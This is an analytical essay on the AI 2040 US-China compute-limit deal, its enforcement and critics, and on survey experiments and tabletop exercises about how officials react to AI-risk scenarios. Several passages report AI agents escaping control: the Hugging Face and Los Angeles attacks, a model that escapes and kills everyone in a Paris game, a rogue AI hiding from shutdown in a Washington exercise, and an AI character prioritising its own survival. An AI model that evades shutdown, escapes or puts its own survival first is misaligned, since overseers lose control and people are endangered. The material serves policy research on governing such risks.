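The main example of cheating in AI 2040 is a secret Chinese project that runs smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. Plan A does not depend on inspectors finding it. AI 2040 argues that the secret project would be too slow to matter for years, and that the open projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead of it.

A rough rule that Kokotajlo gave Lawfare in August 2026 shows why. He guessed that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. By that rule, a secret project with the missing 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need about eight years to do research that would take one year with all of them. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

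Some people think a small secret project could move much faster. Kokotajlo replies that if such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies, with far more chips, could probably do it in a few months. Anyone who rejects the deal because they fear a secret project should therefore fear the race even more. This is a good reply to someone who thinks racing is safe, but it doesn't make cheating on the deal any harder.

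A commenter on the launch post took this worry further, arguing that researchers might publish a method so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, and that controlling big data centres would then achieve little. The commenter wanted restrictions on publishing AI research. The AI Futures Project team replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that it was open to stricter rules if politicians would support them.

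Ordinary computers could also become a loophole. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander argues that to exploit it, China would need to use 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's computers and could not do so in secret. If consumer hardware makers were on course to double their output, Plan A might require them to limit production or redesign their chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

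The authors worry more about the deal collapsing than about secret projects, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by the team. Both countries keep building data centres while the deal lasts, so after several years they might have a hundred times as much computing power. If a war over Taiwan then ended the inspections, research that would have taken a year before the deal would take about five weeks, by Kokotajlo's rule.

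AI 2040 proposes a remedy called "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Engineers could design the chips to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. More crudely, America could build its new data centres in a country like Mongolia, and China could build its own in one like Canada. The other side could easily seize these data centres, and the owners would probably wreck the chips first. The older data centres would survive, so both countries would be roughly back where they started, without having fired missiles at each other's territory.

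| Breach | How others would notice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Small secret project | They might not | Keep the open projects ahead of it |
| Alarming research at a licensed site | Published records | Diplomatic pressure or tariffs, with destruction as a last resort |
| A country ends the inspections | Immediately | Probably destroy the new data centres |

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that this would work. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares building the new data centres to putting up flammable structures while holding back a fire. Davidson also points out that a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would soon lose its own, and much of its economy would depend on them by then, so it might not respond to a breach. He would rather limit new data centres and let algorithms improve, because a country that broke that deal would still need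 time to build more of them.

Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because plentiful computing power would let companies use safer kinds of AI even if they were less efficient. But he concedes that the threat might fail. In his example, America breaks the deal. A new president supports companies that say they have found a safe path to superintelligence, and other countries half believe them and are too afraid of the economic damage to act. He says this would still be better than the present race, since everyone would have had several more years to study the problem. That may be true, but his example implies that the deal is weakest when a breach looks only moderately dangerous.

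### Would either country sign?

Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He doesn't expect them to want a deal while they hold both views. They might change their minds after more incidents like the Hugging Face attack. They might also realise that America's chip advantage will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives, in which case an enforced tie would be better for them than losing.

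This is an inference from China's position, not a report of what Chinese officials have said about either scenario. Elsewhere in the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said that he finds the politics of AI hard to predict, so he asks what would be in people's interest. He also said that people may be confused about their interests. Governments may be confused about theirs too, so the forecast that matters most to someone asking whether China would pause is among the least certain in the plan.

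China's motive for a deal also depends on its being behind. In a reply to a critical post, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, the team conceded that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up, though America would then have more reason to want a deal. A treaty requires both governments to be worried at the same time, and their relative position in the race tends to worry only one of them. The danger of losing control of AI could worry both, so persuading officials of it matters even to a plan that assumes rivalry.

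Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the two countries would want incompatible terms. Beijing would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. China would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspectors can check whether a country is obeying a limit, but they can't resolve the disagreement over who should be ahead when the limit takes effect.

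Kokotajlo's partial answer is that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout the scenario, so it would not give up everything. He also thinks Americans have reasons to want a deal even if they doubt that AI could escape control. A president or chief executive who commanded an army of superintelligent AIs might end American democracy, and other nuclear powers might start a war to prevent America from dominating them. Someone who wants America to beat China because America is a democracy should care about both dangers.

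Kokotajlo said the United States was probably less likely than China to want a deal, though he didn't feel strongly about it. Americans are more likely to take loss of control seriously, but the country in the lead finds it easier to believe that everything is fine. Vance and Senator Joni Ernst both spoke as though China were the obstacle to a pause, but if Kokotajlo is right, their own government may be the bigger obstacle.

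To people who say Washington would never agree, he points to how quickly the Trump administration went from opposing licences for AI to taking an Anthropic model off the market, and to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was unthinkable until Germany invaded the Soviet Union. These examples show that governments can reverse themselves in a crisis. The Anthropic case is weaker support for a treaty, because American officials acted alone and did not have to trust Beijing.

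The authors put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5 to 20 per cent. After the Hugging Face attack, Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the all-out race, from 30 to 20 per cent. He was encouraged that about a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition calling for governments to be able to slow AI down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

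### Is the slowdown too slow, or too fast?

People who want AI to advance as quickly as possible objected to the plan as soon as it came out. "We're not exactly de-growthers", Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, AI that has stopped at the level of top human experts still doubles the economy about once a year, whereas the economy now grows 3 or 4 per cent a year. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a share of the wealth AI produces.

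This reply works only for people who already expect AI to become that powerful. Someone who thinks it will be a useful but ordinary technology would see the inspections and limits as a burden with little benefit. Alexander accepts this, writing that he is "wrong about everything" if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

Other critics would go further and shut down AI development, as in Plan S. Kokotajlo's main objection is that a shutdown would not last and the race would then resume. Alexander cites New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that such deals could hold for decades.

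He does not think Plan A would be safe, either. Even if governments adopted it, he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at around 15 per cent. He worries most that regulators would approve a dangerous AI because they thought it was safe. That could happen even if China complied perfectly, so an official who asks only whether China would pause overlooks what the authors consider the most likely way for the plan to fail.

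### What the authors now say about the race with China

When Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo in 2025 what people most misunderstood about AI 2027, he said that some readers thought the authors were more certain than they were. He did not mention officials reading it as a reason to race. A year later he was more worried about that. Richard Ngo, a critic of AI 2040, had argued that the team was unintentionally strengthening a harmful story about a race with China, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right.

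He said the team wrote so much about the race because "that's where D.C. is at", and it wanted to start from policymakers' existing views and then show them a way out. Ngo would rather challenge the idea of a race, since a country that builds superintelligence in a hurry loses control of it and so wins nothing.

In the argument over AI 2027, Gyges can cite Kokotajlo's admission that the framing may have done harm, and Gyges's critics can cite Kokotajlo's explanation of why the authors chose it. Zvi Mowshowitz is less troubled, and judges in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the new scenario includes roughly the right amount of discussion of a race.

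The criticism changed what Kokotajlo recommends. In AI 2040, Congress passes only modest laws before the deal with China. He now calls this approach "too DC-brained", because it accepts that America can't regulate AI until China does. He wants the United States to limit its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. American diplomats would be more convincing if their country had already made some of the sacrifices, and many American voters want regulation whatever China does.

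For instance, the government could require AI companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. Kokotajlo guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. The requirement is a milder form of the limit he proposed to the Senate in September.

Timing is another reason to act domestically first. The deal in the story begins in 2029, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. His team's November forecasts are earlier still. If they are right, a government that waits for Beijing's answer before acting could still be negotiating when the takeoff begins.

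Kokotajlo has also become somewhat more hopeful about governments. In AI 2027, the leading company in effect captures the US administration. He told 80,000 Hours that the real administration had been more willing to stand up to AI companies than he expected, and that members of Congress were now discussing loss of control. But he thought alignment was going worse than expected, since the 2026 part of AI 2027 includes nothing as blatant as the Hugging Face attack.

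People outside the United States have also imitated AI 2027. Kokotajlo welcomed *Europe 2031*, a scenario he described as clearly inspired by AI 2027, though he did not agree with all of it. It shows that the format appealed to people thinking about Europe's future, but not whether officials in Brussels or London had read AI 2027 or what they thought of it.

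## Experiments and role-play exercises on how such scenarios affect people

Nobody can know what JD Vance would have said about a pause if he had not read AI 2027. An experiment can measure a text's effect by giving it to people chosen at random and comparing their answers with those of similar people who did not read it. No such experiment with AI 2027 and officials is widely known. Researchers have tested shorter warnings this way, but on the public rather than on officials. Some officials have taken part in role-play exercises with plots close to the scenario's, but these had no comparison group and so cannot show cause and effect.

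### Do warnings of catastrophe make people more worried?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

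One group read five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI causing a catastrophe. Another read about harms AI already causes, and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points. That increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

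Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of nearer harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause the nearer harms than a catastrophe. An official who came to fear losing control of AI might therefore still care about fraud or jobs.

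The effect on officials could be larger or smaller. A long story with characters and a plot, like AI 2027, might affect readers more than five headlines would. But politicians may be harder to sway because they hear warnings constantly and have public positions to defend. The experiments also took place two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and people who have since heard about a real attack may react differently to a hypothetical one.

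A bigger limitation is that the article reports how dangerous people thought AI was, not what they wanted governments to do, although the second experiment did ask about support for AI policies. Someone can become more worried without changing their mind about a pause. Official A in the earlier worked example would pause only at a risk of about 44 per cent, so a warning that raised the official's estimate from 30 to 40 per cent would not lead the official to pause.

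Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that warnings of extinction are a good way to get the public to act. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see where they fit into the story. Their message tests supported talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Seeing where they fit in may be less of a problem for officials, since a senator or a White House adviser, unlike most readers of AI 2027, might one day sit on a committee that decides whether to shut down an AI.

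### Does worry turn into support for a slowdown?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk and among people who knew more about it. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

This is a correlation, so making someone more worried might not make them want more regulation. The question was also very broad, since respondents said how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". Vance, who wants to "regulate smartly", could agree with that and still oppose a pause.

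Gyges's criticism of AI 2027 depends on a different effect, that a story about rivalry with China makes readers less willing to slow down. No widely known experiment from 2025 or 2026 tested whether presenting AI as a race with China changes support for regulation or a slowdown. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race rationale undercuts international coordination, and notes that China's position paper on AI governance warns against any framework that might contain the country's progress. That warning helps explain why a treaty would be difficult, but governments might have been just as unwilling to cooperate if nobody had called it a race.

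According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, met experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions to discuss how the government could prepare for AGI, including for a loss of control. The participants broadly agreed that more autonomous AI could seriously threaten the economy, national security and global stability, though they were unsure when. But people who accept an invitation to such a meeting usually take the subject seriously already. Surveying a random sample of members and their staff with identical questions would give a much better picture of Congress as a whole.

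### What people do when they play the government

Role-play exercises let researchers watch people choose between racing, slowing down and making a deal. Four of them come closest to the question of how officials would react to AI 2027:

| Exercise | Players | Main choice | What tipped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | 50 people in four runs | Confront China or work with it | Whom they blamed for an attack |
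| Two Moonshots (RAND) | Six runs | Speed up or seek an understanding with China | Whether they put more weight on China or on unsafe AI |
| Intelligence Rising, Paris | 12 people | Raced | Distrust of the other teams |
| AI 2027 exercise, Washington | AI thinkers and current or former officials | Shut AI down worldwide | An AI that had obviously gone rogue |

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. In the standard version, 10 to 16 people spend two hours acting as the President's senior national security advisers. They hear about a crisis, recommend a response, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

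*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario. The runs began in spring 2025, around the time AI 2027 came out. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In one run, all 11 players came from government. The scenario opened after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible until a week later in the game, when investigators confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

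The players' plans depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully, in a way that would also deter or pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they thought America would have to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they asked for better ways to trace an attack.

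This is encouraging for people who want to make the control warning persuasive, because it suggests that national security officials do not treat every AI crisis as a contest with China. They were prepared to work with Beijing once the culprit was an AI, even though the deaths and damage were the same. But the players learned for certain that AI agents were out of control, which is the hardest part of the argument to establish. The committee in AI 2027 has only ambiguous evidence about Agent-4. Officials who would cooperate with China after such an attack might also still refuse to slow down before one.

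Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise first heard that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed America up. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. This report is separate from the other one with the same main title.

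The split closely matches the two messages in AI 2027. It also suggests that players' existing beliefs shaped how they read the crisis, since everyone had heard the same briefing. Predd and colleagues also found that players who believed reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage were more willing to act aggressively and bypass the government's usual procedures. AI 2027 says the leader's advantage will be decisive, so it may push some readers towards racing even though it warns them about losing control.

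*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In July 2026, members and staff of two House committees, including the China committee, played through a Taiwan crisis with AI-backed cyberattacks, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The danger in that game was China using AI rather than AI acting for itself, so players got more practice with the message about competition than with the warning about losing control of AI. The game does show that researchers can get legislators to take part in such exercises.

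### Games about the race to superintelligence

Intelligence Rising is an older game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several years of AI progress. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Players typically tried to gather researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and relations between the players became less stable. Because the study relies on facilitators' observations, it is better for finding patterns than for estimating what share of games end in a race or a deal.

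TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. With human-level AI already within reach, no team spent anything on safety research that turn, and each suspected the others' intentions. In 2027 one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone.

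Intelligence Rising's designers believe that very powerful AI will probably arrive soon and be dangerous, and they built both beliefs into the rules, so the game's outcomes are not evidence that a race would end in extinction. The game can still show that people who distrust each other race even after being told about the danger. In Paris, the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, warned players that a catastrophe was only a matter of time, and they carried on. However, players may take risks in a game that they would not take in office, and Gruetzemacher said his aim was to give them a "more visceral sense" of how fast things could go wrong.

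The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise based on AI 2027. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes about a dozen people playing characters such as the President and the President's chief of staff, with one person representing the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round covers a few months, and AI improves at the scenario's pace. The player acting as the AI rolls dice to determine the AI's values. Adler's AI had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil.

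The exercise uses dice to decide whether the AI is misaligned, which the story settles in advance. But the pace of takeoff is fixed, so players cannot find that it is slower than the team forecast. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen". An official with that view can take part in the exercise without changing their mind.

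*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account, describes a session in Washington whose players included well-known AI thinkers and current and former senior government officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the players agreed to unplug the servers around the world. That took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players concluded that it would probably have outmanoeuvred everyone.

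These players slowed down and got other countries to join them, but only after a warning nobody could dispute. Their experience is a reason to doubt officials who say they would pause once AI started getting out of control, because a pause may come too late to help.

The character descriptions can also decide the result. One person who played two of the AI Futures Project's games said that humans won easily when the American leadership was unusually competent and worried about AI, because it negotiated a pause. When China had those qualities and the other players behaved as expected, the AIs won easily, because China was behind and had little to offer a country that did not want to stop. Since the players' roles specified how worried they were, the two games offer some evidence about which country has the leverage to get a deal, but none about what would make a real president afraid.

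The White House has held exercises like these too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a classified process in which officials from several departments planned for AGI and role-played the United States and China as opponents. While in office he became more worried that AI could go catastrophically wrong. He said that winning the race would be worth nothing without safety. Sullivan therefore combined the two messages well before AI 2027, although only people with access to the records could tell how much the exercises contributed.

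### Stories that make AI's course look inevitable

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that the main stories about AI present its future as more or less settled, and that this narrows the policies governments consider. If governments assume superintelligence is inevitable, they may ask who should build it and how to contain it, but not whether to build it or whether to use ordinary AI in policing and hospitals.

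They reached this view by closely reading one text for each of three camps. MIRI's *The Problem* represented people who fear extinction, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented those who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and a statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute represented critics of AI's present harms. For each text they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still influence the outcome.

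Oldenburg and Papyshev studied only three texts, not including AI 2027, and describe their work as a snapshot. They did not interview policymakers or compare what officials considered before and after reading such texts, so their claim about narrowing is a hypothesis about readers derived from the texts. One of their examples complicates this claim, because MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" and be ready to halt AI development, which is a larger intervention than most officials have considered.

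They do cite an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The four countries still developed different policies, which suggests that governments that believe AI is inevitable have a fair amount of room to choose their policies.

AI 2027 partly fits the argument, because the vote on Agent-4 makes it clear that people have a choice. But superintelligence arrives within months either way, and no government in the story decides against building it. A reader might learn that the decision matters but see only two options, to race straight through or to stop briefly and then race. AI 2040 adds a third option, a verified slowdown lasting a decade. An experiment could test whether readers who see that option are more likely to support it.

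### A test that could settle the question

A direct test would give parts of AI 2027 to congressional staff and federal agency officials. About two weeks beforehand, researchers would ask them what they thought about AI and China and whether they already knew the scenario. On the day, everyone would read the same short summary of the story up to the vote on Agent-4. The researchers would then randomly assign people to read the race ending, the slowdown ending, both endings in random order, or neither. The two endings would be summaries of equal length, and Gyges and one of the scenario's defenders should both approve the wording.

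The researchers can use the group that stops reading at the vote to measure what the endings add. To measure the effect of the whole story, they would need a fifth group that reads an article on something else, because the group that stops at the vote would also have read about the stolen model and the close race.

Afterwards, everyone would answer three versions of the question Douthat put to Vance. Should the United States pause if its AI seems to be getting out of control? In the first version, China carries on; in the second, nobody knows what China will do; in the third, inspectors have confirmed that China has stopped. Respondents would also divide an imaginary budget between more capable AI, safety research and equipment for verifying a treaty, and say whether they wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and why. The reason is essential because a reader who took in either message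 might want the controls.

Researchers could compare officials with the public by reusing questions from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). Respondents rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with statements for and against regulation that slows AI down. Including both helps to identify people who agree with everything. The survey also asked about a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans.

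Compared with the group that read neither ending, the readers' answers should change in different ways depending on what they took from the story:

| What readers took from the ending | Pause if China carries on | Pause if China has verifiably stopped | Safety spending | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control warning | More support | More support | Up | Little change |
| Competition message | Less support | Little change | Little change | More support, to win |
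| Both | Little change | More support | Up | More support, to buy time |
| Neither | No change | No change | No change | No change |

If Gyges is right, the slowdown ending should produce answers like those in the second row. His critics would expect the race ending to produce the first or third. The endings might also make people who already fear China more eager to race and people who already fear AI more eager to stop. The average would then hardly change, so the earlier questionnaire would be needed to detect these effects.

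The test would need about 1,000 people, split into four groups, to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Hoes and Gilardi's results would amount to roughly that if answers on their five-point scale had a standard deviation of about one point. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect, or 16 ÷ 0.25² = 256. Congress has only 535 voting members, so most participants would have to be staff. An effect twice as large would need only about 250 people in total.

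Colleagues talk to each other, so it would be safer to give everyone in an office the same text, but each extra person would then add less information. If five people took part per office and their views had a correlation of 0.1, the researchers would need about 40 per cent more participants, or around 1,400 in total.

Answers given minutes after reading may not last, and officials may act differently when their party leaders are watching. The researchers could repeat the questions three months later. They could also offer every participant two briefings, one on verifying an AI treaty and one on enforcing chip controls, and record who signs up for each.

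One part of Gyges's argument would still be untested, since China is the rival in both endings. To isolate the effect of China as the rival, some participants could read versions in which OpenBrain's closest competitor is another American company, similar to the race Kokotajlo described to the Senate. If readers became less willing to pause only when the competitor was Chinese, the rivalry with China, not the plot, would be responsible. Adding these versions would double the number of groups, so it would make sense to try them on the public first.
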